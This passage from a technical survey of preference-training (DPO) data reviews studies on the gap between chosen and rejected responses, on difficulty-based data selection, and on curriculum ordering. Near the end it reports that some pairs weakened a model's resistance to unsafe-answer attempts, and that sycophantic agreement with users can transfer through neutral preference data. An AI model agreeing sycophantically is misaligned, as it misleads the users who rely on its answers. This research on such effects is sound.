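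### How wide a gap, and how good a chosen response

To see what drives the gains, Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and the pair gap was the difference between the two models' average ratings.

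The learner's average benchmark score rose as the gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. These data and the best small-model pairs both lie past the point where the curve flattens, which would explain why the two did equally well.

Geng and colleagues also grouped the data sets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and compared the best result from each group. With the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the learner, the gain was smaller than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the learner, using a stronger one made little difference. Comparing best results favors larger models, since the 72B model could be paired with six others and the 1.5B model with only one, so this method of selection doesn't explain why the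 gains leveled off.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from models stronger than the learner, and stronger models helped more. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. The learner had already been trained with SFT on strong responses, so it may have had little left to gain from more.

Two of the 21 data sets, which paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B and 14B models, made the learner worse than before training. The log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, which is called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the learner's own, because training then suppresses good behavior. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which pairs from a much improved policy barely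 helped the starting model. However, the two harmful data sets also had small quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses, so the strength of the rejected responses may not be the only cause.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a random point in $d$ dimensions, and its true label depends on which side of a plane through the origin it is on. A classifier also splits the points with a plane through the origin, and is defined by the direction $\theta$ perpendicular to that plane. Its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$, divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° off, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off.

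Both teachers label every input. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The part of $v$ that points along the true direction is $\cos 54° - \cos 72° = 0.28$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, however good the student already is.

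The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three angles (student, better teacher, worse teacher), and $e_0$ and $e_v$ for the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. With the student's direction scaled to length one, a small step helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot e_v .$$

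The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teachers with these accuracies can improve the student.

The possible improvement is modest. If all the errors are perpendicular, the student peaks at 80.2%. Training for about twice as long brings it back to 80%, and training indefinitely moves it toward $v$, which is only 57% accurate. This resembles the overshoot in the headings test. The peak is higher if the teachers make similar mistakes, because shared errors cancel in $v$, and it reaches 81.6% when the cosine between the two teachers' errors is 0.9. This may be one advantage of pairing models from the same family, although the errors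 of language models may not behave like random directions.

### Evidence that the chosen response matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. For each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they used a reward model to sort responses from various models into five quality tiers. They varied the tier of the chosen response and the tier of the rejected response one at a time. Before training, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval.

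| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Both changes widen the gap between the two responses, so a wider gap can't fully explain the larger gain.

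Pan and colleagues then separated the quality of the responses from the gap between them more carefully. The next table gives quality scores and gaps on the reward model's scale, where higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Average score of chosen responses | Pair gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
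| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.34 to 4.51, while keeping the chosen responses the same, added less than a point. Improving the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points with the gap held near 3.5.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. If chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_r$, they prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

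$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times as probable relative to one equally common in both. Pan and colleagues point out that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$. They infer that a model can't reasonably be expected to write much better responses than the chosen ones.

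But the formula allows this. Suppose that quality scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected ones and 6 for the learner's own. The ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$ then grows by a factor of 2.7 with each extra point of quality, however high the quality already is. The formula moves the learner's average to 7 if $\beta = 1$ and to 16 if $\beta = 0.1$. This is a pure case of delta learning, including the overshoot. The calculation assumes that the ratio keeps growing at the same rate far above the quality of almost all the training responses, which the data can't confirm.

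Pan and colleagues' argument is stronger when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy keeps supplying new rejected ones. They show that, for small $\beta$, DPO then approximates SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty on drift, because raising or lowering the probability of a policy's own samples, all with equal weight, has no net effect on average. In their UltraFeedback test, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 35.8%. A chosen response weaker than the learner's own would do harm in this setup, because the pair would reward the worse answer. Delta learning needs a rejected response that is even weaker than the chosen one.

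Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different ranges of gaps tested. Geng and colleagues found that the size of the gap matters only up to a point, and Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps beyond that point. Their smallest gap was 1.34, but it was measured on a different scale from GPT-4o's ratings, so a gap of 0.55 on one scale has no known equivalent on the other.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining differences between results. Pan and colleagues' clearest differences are on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, models trained on the four data sets that used the worst responses as the rejected ones all scored between 78.6% and 80.4%, with no steady rise. AlpacaEval scores also varied most in Geng and colleagues' main test, from 15.8% to 36.1% across the three small-model data sets, while scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, varied by two points. Averaging over eleven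 benchmarks hides much of this variation.

Results still conflict on whether it helps to improve chosen responses beyond the learner's own level. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from further improvement, whereas Pan and colleagues' scores kept rising up to the best tier. The difference may come from how they obtained better responses. Geng and colleagues used a larger model for every prompt, while Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, which may select more directly for what AlpacaEval's judge rates highly.

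Pan and colleagues also mixed in some rejected responses from the learner itself. When these made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with the best chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% gave no further gain. With good chosen responses, adding the learner's own rejected responses had a larger effect than any change in the quality of the rejected responses, which fits the concern about pushing down responses that the model is already unlikely to produce.

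### Choosing pairs from the learner's own range

In both of these studies, other models wrote most of the responses, so likelihood distance could vary along with quality. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, avoided this by sampling 200 responses per prompt from the learner. They scored the responses with a reward model and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

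The usual practice is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Xiao and colleagues found that this works less well when the number of samples grows large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% on AlpacaEval with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Across the four models they tested, the best choice for the rejected response was usually one scoring about two standard deviations below the mean ($\mu - 2\sigma$).

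| Rejected response | AlpacaEval, highest-scoring response chosen | AlpacaEval, response near $\mu+2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Very small gaps gave poor results here, as in Geng and colleagues' series. When the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, it hardly mattered where the rejected response fell between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$. That matches Pan and colleagues' finding for pairs whose gap is already wide.

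Neither account predicts the drop at the bottom. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because pairs of extremes reached the lowest training loss but not the best performance. They add that the gap between the extremes grows with the number of samples, so the loss saturates and the learning signal fades. In this second argument, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's implied scores.

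A likelier reason is that the worst of several hundred attempts is unusual. It may be garbled or off topic, or the reward model may have misjudged it. A model can quickly learn to avoid such a response without learning anything about its usual mistakes. If the response is also improbable under the model, lowering its probability further may cause squeezing.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu - 2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, it lies on average at about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$, but their results show little difference between the two positions. With this rule, performance generally improved as they raised the number of samples from 5 to 200. Its advantage over a well-tuned baseline may be small, since an earlier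 group reported 48.2% for the same model with DPO and five samples, close to the 49.1% that Xiao and colleagues reached with 400.

### Gaps in quality and irrelevant differences

Two responses with a wide pair gap may also differ in length, tone or formatting, and a model can learn those differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose dividing the pair gap by the total difference between the responses:

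$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' reward scores, and $\sigma$ is again the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The edit distance $\Delta e$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $\Delta p$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. It differs from likelihood distance, since two equally improbable responses have a $\Delta p$ of zero.

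Across many data sets, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log probability. Data sets from a single source tended to have the highest DCRM, so part of DCRM's correlation may reflect other advantages of using one source.

Selecting pairs by DCRM from a fixed pool of responses is a better test. Using responses from Mistral-7B, Huang and Goyal trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the pairs with the largest reward difference and, separately, on those with the highest DCRM. The high-DCRM pairs had a smaller average reward difference (0.018 instead of 0.021) and a much smaller edit distance (339 tokens instead of 526), but they raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.4% to 21.7%. A smaller reward difference can thus be more useful if less of the difference between the responses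 is irrelevant. With Llama-2-7B-Chat's own responses, which are probably already similar, selecting by DCRM made almost no difference.

Similarity alone does not make a pair useful. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward difference from the formula and picked the most similar pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval instead of 22.4%. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement gives another reason to avoid nearly identical pairs.

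One of Huang and Goyal's comparisons appears to contradict Geng and colleagues. They paired responses from Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B and used the pairs to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 14.2% before training. When they used a reward model to choose the winner of each pair, the score rose to 20.0%. When they always chose the response from Gemma, the stronger model, the score fell to 10.3%. Both runs used the same responses, and only about 30% of the labels differed.

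The choice of generators is the most likely explanation. Gemma and Mistral come from different developers and differ consistently in style. Gemma uses more emojis, for example. If Gemma's response is always preferred, the learner can lower its loss by copying Gemma's habits, which helps less when the labels vary from pair to pair. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 probably share more of their style, so the larger model's advantage lies more in the content. The size rule was also a little more accurate for Qwen, although GPT-4o judged the Qwen pairs and a reward model judged the Gemma and Mistral pairs.

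### Use in open models

Ai2, the research institute that develops Tülu and Olmo, adopted delta learning for Olmo 3. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first tried to improve the preference data from OLMo 2 by using better models to write the responses. The new data was no better than the old, probably because all the models were now so good that chosen and rejected responses no longer differed meaningfully. The developers then rebuilt the pairs to widen the gap, using a GPT model as the judge, and these pairs clearly outperformed the old data. They combined them with pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and found that the two kinds improved different skills.

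Olmo 3 is better evidence for the importance of the gap than for using weak chosen responses, because Qwen 3 32B is a strong model, particularly compared with the smaller Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters. The pairs also had a length bias, so the developers had to filter them. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one.

Weak-over-weaker pairs have had some success in reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs from 7B and 3B reasoning models improved the learner about as much as pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with answers checked by a program. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also reports a failure, in which preferring a 7B search model's responses to those of its 3B version lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. Across the paper's seven sources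 of pairs, the chosen responses were right more often than the rejected ones, but only 18% to 24% of pairs had one right and one wrong final answer. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong.

The broadest challenge so far comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026). Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained an average of 3.2 points over seven benchmarks from a mixed preference data set designed for OLMo 2, but only 0.2 from pairs in which a response from Qwen 3 4B or 32B was preferred to one from Qwen 3 0.6B. In six further runs with such pairs, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 1.6. A mismatch between prompts and learner doesn't seem to be the cause, because OLMo 2 1B, the model the mixed set was made for, still gained less than a point when the Qwen models answered that set's prompts. Even within one model family, a large difference in size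 evidently doesn't guarantee a useful gap between paired responses.

A model that gives better responses in general can still be worse in a specific respect. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, Tülu-3-8B-SFT resisted 90.1% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers. After training on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B's response was preferred to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, it resisted 74.7%. They suggest that it learned this weakness from the pairs, since the 3B model resisted fewer attempts than the 1.5B model (57.6% compared with 71.1%). That can't be the full explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1% with the original Tülu 3 data. They think the prompts, which all these data sets share, are partly responsible.

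*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn a tendency to agree with users from preference pairs whose content is neutral. The data sets tested include Olmo 3's own and pairs in which a Qwen 3 32B response is preferred over one from Qwen 3 0.6B. Filtering out sycophantic responses may not prevent the transfer, since no single response has to show the tendency.

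## Experiments on examples too hard for the model

The experiments described so far varied the responses. Other researchers sort an existing data set by difficulty and train the same model on different parts of it, but they define "hard" in different ways. A prompt can be hard because the model rarely responds well to it, such as a competition problem it solves once in a hundred attempts. A pair can be hard because its two responses are nearly equal in quality, even if the prompt is trivial. A pair can also count as hard if the model keeps ranking it wrongly after training on similar pairs, either because the model lacks a skill or because the label is wrong.

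Prompt complexity and the pair gap can vary independently. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between them in UltraFeedback.

### Pairs that the model keeps ranking wrongly

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the hardest pairs damage preference training because they exceed the model's capacity. To check that difficulty is a stable property, they trained each of four models ten times, using a different subset of UltraFeedback each time, and recorded when the model learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs. A pair counted as learned once its implied score difference stayed above 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the chosen response wins. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs.

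Testing every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used held-out loss as a substitute. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses. A loss above 0.69 means the model ranks the pair wrongly. The average loss correlated with the average learning time at 0.92 or 0.93 for each of the four models.

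They then trained four SFT models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner set of 7,000 pairs from Argilla. When the pairs came in order from easy to hard, win rates rose and then fell as the hardest pairs arrived. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

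The Selective DPO method keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Mistral-7B reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 27.1% with this method, compared with 15.1% with ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%.

Larger models could use more of the data. Qwen2.5 models trained on the Argilla pairs performed best with the easiest 64% of the data at 3B, 71% at 7B and 81% at 14B. These percentages are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. A 7B model also did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3B model than with its own.

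### Missing skills or wrong labels

Hard pairs might simply be mislabeled. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs when training Mistral-7B, but performance still fell. This makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing all of them would correct that 30% and corrupt the other 70%. On UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's ranking. This raised adjusted win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points, though it could correct only the errors that the reward model detected.

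Distribution shift was another possible cause, since the hard pairs might differ so much from the easy ones that a model forgets what it learned earlier. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a higher or lower learning rate. None of these tests directly shows that the model lacks a skill. Gao and colleagues infer this by ruling out alternatives and from the trend with model size, but a larger model may just be better at learning from odd pairs without side effects.

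The examples Gao and colleagues print suggest that some hard pairs require more skill, while others have the wrong label. Pairs near the point where Mistral-7B's performance began to fall have correct labels and need skills such as adding long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled". In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of childish giggling. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response has a similarly gushing style, answering a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets with an excited ramble, while the rejected response is just "Yes." A model that has learned from the rest of the data to avoid this style will rank such a pair against its label, however capable it is. Held-out loss therefore measures conflict with the rest of the data as well as missing skill.

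Leaving out hard pairs can also hurt performance. All four models scored lower on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B did worst, with 14.5% instead of 30.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%.

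*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends almost the opposite selection, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implied score difference. Gao and colleagues discard this kind of pair, since the DPO loss rises as the difference shrinks. The paper reports better results than with the full data in more than 67.5% of cases, which include both reward model training and DPO.

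Their justification is that a small difference gives a pair more weight in the DPO gradient. But they typically compute the difference with another model that has already been through preference training. At the learner's first step, every pair has the same weight, so we can't tell from this argument which pairs will help it. The choice of model may explain part of the conflict with Gao and colleagues, who measure difficulty with models trained on the same data set, starting from the learner itself.

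### Pairs with nearly equal responses

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found, as in the pair-gap experiments, that DPO learns poorly from pairs with a narrow gap. They split UltraFeedback into three levels by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Results improved as the gap widened.

The MixDPO paper argues that pairs whose responses have similar ratings are still useful with a different loss. MixDPO first applies DPO to pairs with ratings at least 0.5 points apart, starting with the widest gaps. It then applies SFT to the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. SFT doesn't lower the probability of the rejected response directly, so it does less harm than DPO when that response is almost as good as the chosen one.

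The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

Selective DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappears here once the win rate is adjusted for length, though its unadjusted win rate is much higher. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their method favors longer responses. MixDPO scores highest on AlpacaEval but lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard.

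Pang and colleagues also tried discarding the narrow-gap pairs, continuing DPO on them, and switching to SFT on them, all starting from the same DPO stage. SFT gave the best length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. In another test, they swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next hardest, so DPO trained on the narrowest gaps and SFT on somewhat wider ones. The score fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. This supports keeping the narrowest-gap pairs out of DPO, although the swap changed the data for both stages.

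SFT helps only within narrow limits. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 rating points, about half the pairs went to SFT and the score fell to 3.8%, almost exactly where the model had started. SFT on all the chosen responses, without any DPO, lowered the score to 0.3%. A short final round of SFT may help partly by limiting the long answers that DPO encourages.

Pang and colleagues think narrow-gap pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, but their own comparisons give this explanation little support. Three losses designed to limit displacement scored between 4.3% and 4.6%, well below ordinary DPO. Removing the top half or top tenth of pairs by CHES score (those with the most similar responses) didn't improve on ordinary DPO either.

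They also trained on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama-3-8B scored 2.7% when both responses were good and 2.9% when both were bad. Both scores are below its starting point, as one might expect if the labels carry no information about quality.

### Prompts that the model answers poorly

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied hard prompts in self-play training, where the model writes five responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst as a preference pair. It measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses and compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts with equally large random samples from the rest. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, averaged over three samples for the easier prompts.

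| Prompts | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Same number of easier prompts | 29.5% | 28.6% | 34.8% |

All three models improved even on the hardest prompts. The two weaker models improved more on easier ones, while Llama-3.1, the strongest of the three, did about equally well on both. For the weaker models, leaving out the hardest quarter of the prompts helped slightly. Keeping only the easiest 30% raised Tülu's score from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. A random 30% did slightly worse than the full set, so the gains didn't come from using fewer prompts.

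One explanation is that a weak model's best response to a hard prompt is still poor. Xiao, Kim and colleagues tested this on Tülu by choosing the best of 20 samples for the hardest prompts instead of the best of five, which didn't help. They also tried using chosen responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. One version matched the original score and another cut it to 26.1%. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit. But Llama's responses also differ from Tülu's in likelihood and style, so their failure to help doesn't show that the prompts were too hard for Tülu.

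The difficulty measure is also uncertain. The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences within a prompt, so training a reward model on pairs does little to put different prompts on the same scale. A low average reward may reflect the type of prompt rather than poor responses. However, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched the four reward-based levels in more than 85% of a sample of prompts, which gives the measure some support.

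### Ordering examples instead of removing them

Curriculum learning presents examples from easy to hard without discarding any. Xiao, Kim and colleagues found no benefit from it: it scored 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for random order. Li and colleagues had more success ordering pairs by both prompt complexity and the gap between the two responses in each pair. They measured complexity by how much perplexity varies across ten responses sampled from the reference model, and used a judge to score the gap.

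The pairs were sorted into a three-by-three grid, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on one cell at a time. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| Order of training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Stages with randomly assigned pairs | 27.8% | 34.5% |
| By prompt complexity | 29.3% | 35.9% |
| By pair gap | 32.1% | 38.5% |
| By both, moving diagonally across the grid | 35.1% | 41.2% |
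| By both, self-paced | 35.6% | 41.8% |

The random stages show that dividing training up doesn't help by itself. Ordering by pair gap accounts for about half the improvement over ordinary DPO, and adding prompt complexity accounts for most of the rest. In the self-paced version, training next moves to the cell where held-out loss has recently fallen most. This path was close to the diagonal one, which may be why self-pacing added so little.

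Unlike Selective DPO, this approach keeps the hard pairs. Its advantage over ordinary DPO was largest where both kinds of difficulty were highest (12.8 points, compared with 4.2 where both were lowest). It also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever drift passes a threshold. Gao and colleagues kept the reference fixed, so the benefit of ordering may depend on updating it. One weakness of the complexity measure is that a request for a poem can produce very varied responses without being hard.

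### When a model can make its own pairs

For problems with checkable answers, a model can make a preference pair from its own responses only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. If each of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

Prompts that the model nearly always solves yield as few pairs as those it nearly always fails. The last column of the table assumes that each response appears in at most one pair, so the number of pairs is the smaller of the number of successes and the number of failures.

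| Success rate $p$ | Chance of at least one success and one failure | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 2.9 |
| 85% | 73% | 1.2 |
| 12.5% | 66% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 |

In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on mathematics problems from 100 attempts each, then trained it with DPO on its own correct and incorrect solutions, with eight attempts per problem. Training only on problems with success rates between 12.5% and 87.5% worked slightly better than training on all of them, by 0.2 points. Training on only easier or only harder problems was significantly worse. The best result came from using the whole sampling budget on problems in the middle range.

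Estimating difficulty from 100 attempts per problem is impractical, so the full method makes three attempts at every problem, then uses the results and a reward model's scores to decide how to allocate the remaining attempts. Over three rounds, its average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than the best alternative's on three of the models tested.

Problems of medium difficulty produce more pairs than hard ones for the same number of attempts, which could explain much of their advantage in these results. The results therefore don't show that training on a pair from a medium problem helps more than training on a pair from a hard one. Extra sampling helps only up to a point, since a model with a 1% success rate needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. For such problems, another model's solution may be the only practical chosen response, even though the learner would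 be unlikely to generate it.

### The 85% rule and matched difficulty

The pair calculation favors a success rate of 50%, but a well-known result puts the best rate at about 85%. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived it for learners that choose between two categories, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. The strength of the evidence is $\Delta$, which is larger for easier tasks. The learner perceives $\Delta$ plus normally distributed noise, and errs when the noise reverses the sign. If its skill $s$ is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise, the error rate is

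$$E = \Phi(-s\Delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning by gradient descent on the error rate increases skill at a speed proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial s} = \Delta\,\varphi(s\Delta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. If the task is too hard, $\Delta$ is near zero and a little more skill barely changes the error rate. If it is too easy, the density is near zero because the learner hardly ever errs. For any level of skill, the expression is largest when $s\Delta = 1$, which gives an error rate of $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.87%. As the learner improves, the best task becomes harder but the best error rate stays the same.

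Learning speed has a fairly flat peak. At 75% accuracy, learning is still 89% as fast as at the optimum, and at 95% accuracy it is 70% as fast. In simulations by Wilson and colleagues, a small neural network that classified handwritten digits learned best at or near 85% accuracy.

The best training accuracy depends on the noise distribution and the learning rule. Wilson and colleagues show that it is 82% for Laplace noise and 75% for Cauchy noise, both of which produce more extreme values than normally distributed noise. If the chance of a correct choice is $\sigma(s\Delta)$, gradient descent works fastest at 82% accuracy when it minimizes the error rate and at 78% when it minimizes $-\log \sigma(s\Delta)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss.

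These learners choose between two categories, so a guess is right half the time and feedback reveals the correct answer. A language model that writes its own training responses can fail every attempt at a mathematics problem, which leaves it no correct solution to learn from. The 85% rule therefore doesn't give a target success rate for preference training, but it does support the broader idea, shared by the challenge point framework in motor learning, that tasks should become harder as the learner improves.

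*ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared easy, matched and hard examples. The name refers to the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks a learner can manage only with help. The experiment used SFT on reference answers rather than preference training. It measured difficulty mostly by likelihood distance (the logarithm of the reference answer's perplexity) and raised the score for some questions the model got wrong.

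Yang and colleagues then estimated the model's ability $\theta$ from its right and wrong answers. They modeled its chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty $b$ as $p = \sigma(\theta - b)$, and selected the questions with the highest $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on medical questions (MedQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and synthetic questions about agriculture (AgriQA) after training on 10% of the data.

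| Training examples | MedQA | GSM8K | AgriQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 41.6% | 90.3% |
| Easiest | 58.8% | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Matched | 60.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Hardest | 52.2% | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| Random | 60.0% | 89.8% | 91.8% |

Matched examples did best on all three data sets. The hardest examples made the model worse at medical questions but were more useful than the easiest ones in mathematics. Random selection scored within 1.2 points of matched selection on every data set, and on MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions, the difference is well within sampling error. Most of the benefit evidently came from not training only on very easy or only on very hard examples.

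## Forgetting and generalization after training on distant responses

Most of the experiments so far scored models on the kind of task the training targeted, or on general chat. Training can also damage abilities it doesn't target, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Distant responses might cause more forgetting, because a model has to change more to fit them. Most of the evidence comes from comparing SFT on another model's answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem itself and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Few experiments measure forgetting after training on preference pairs.

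### Drift from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

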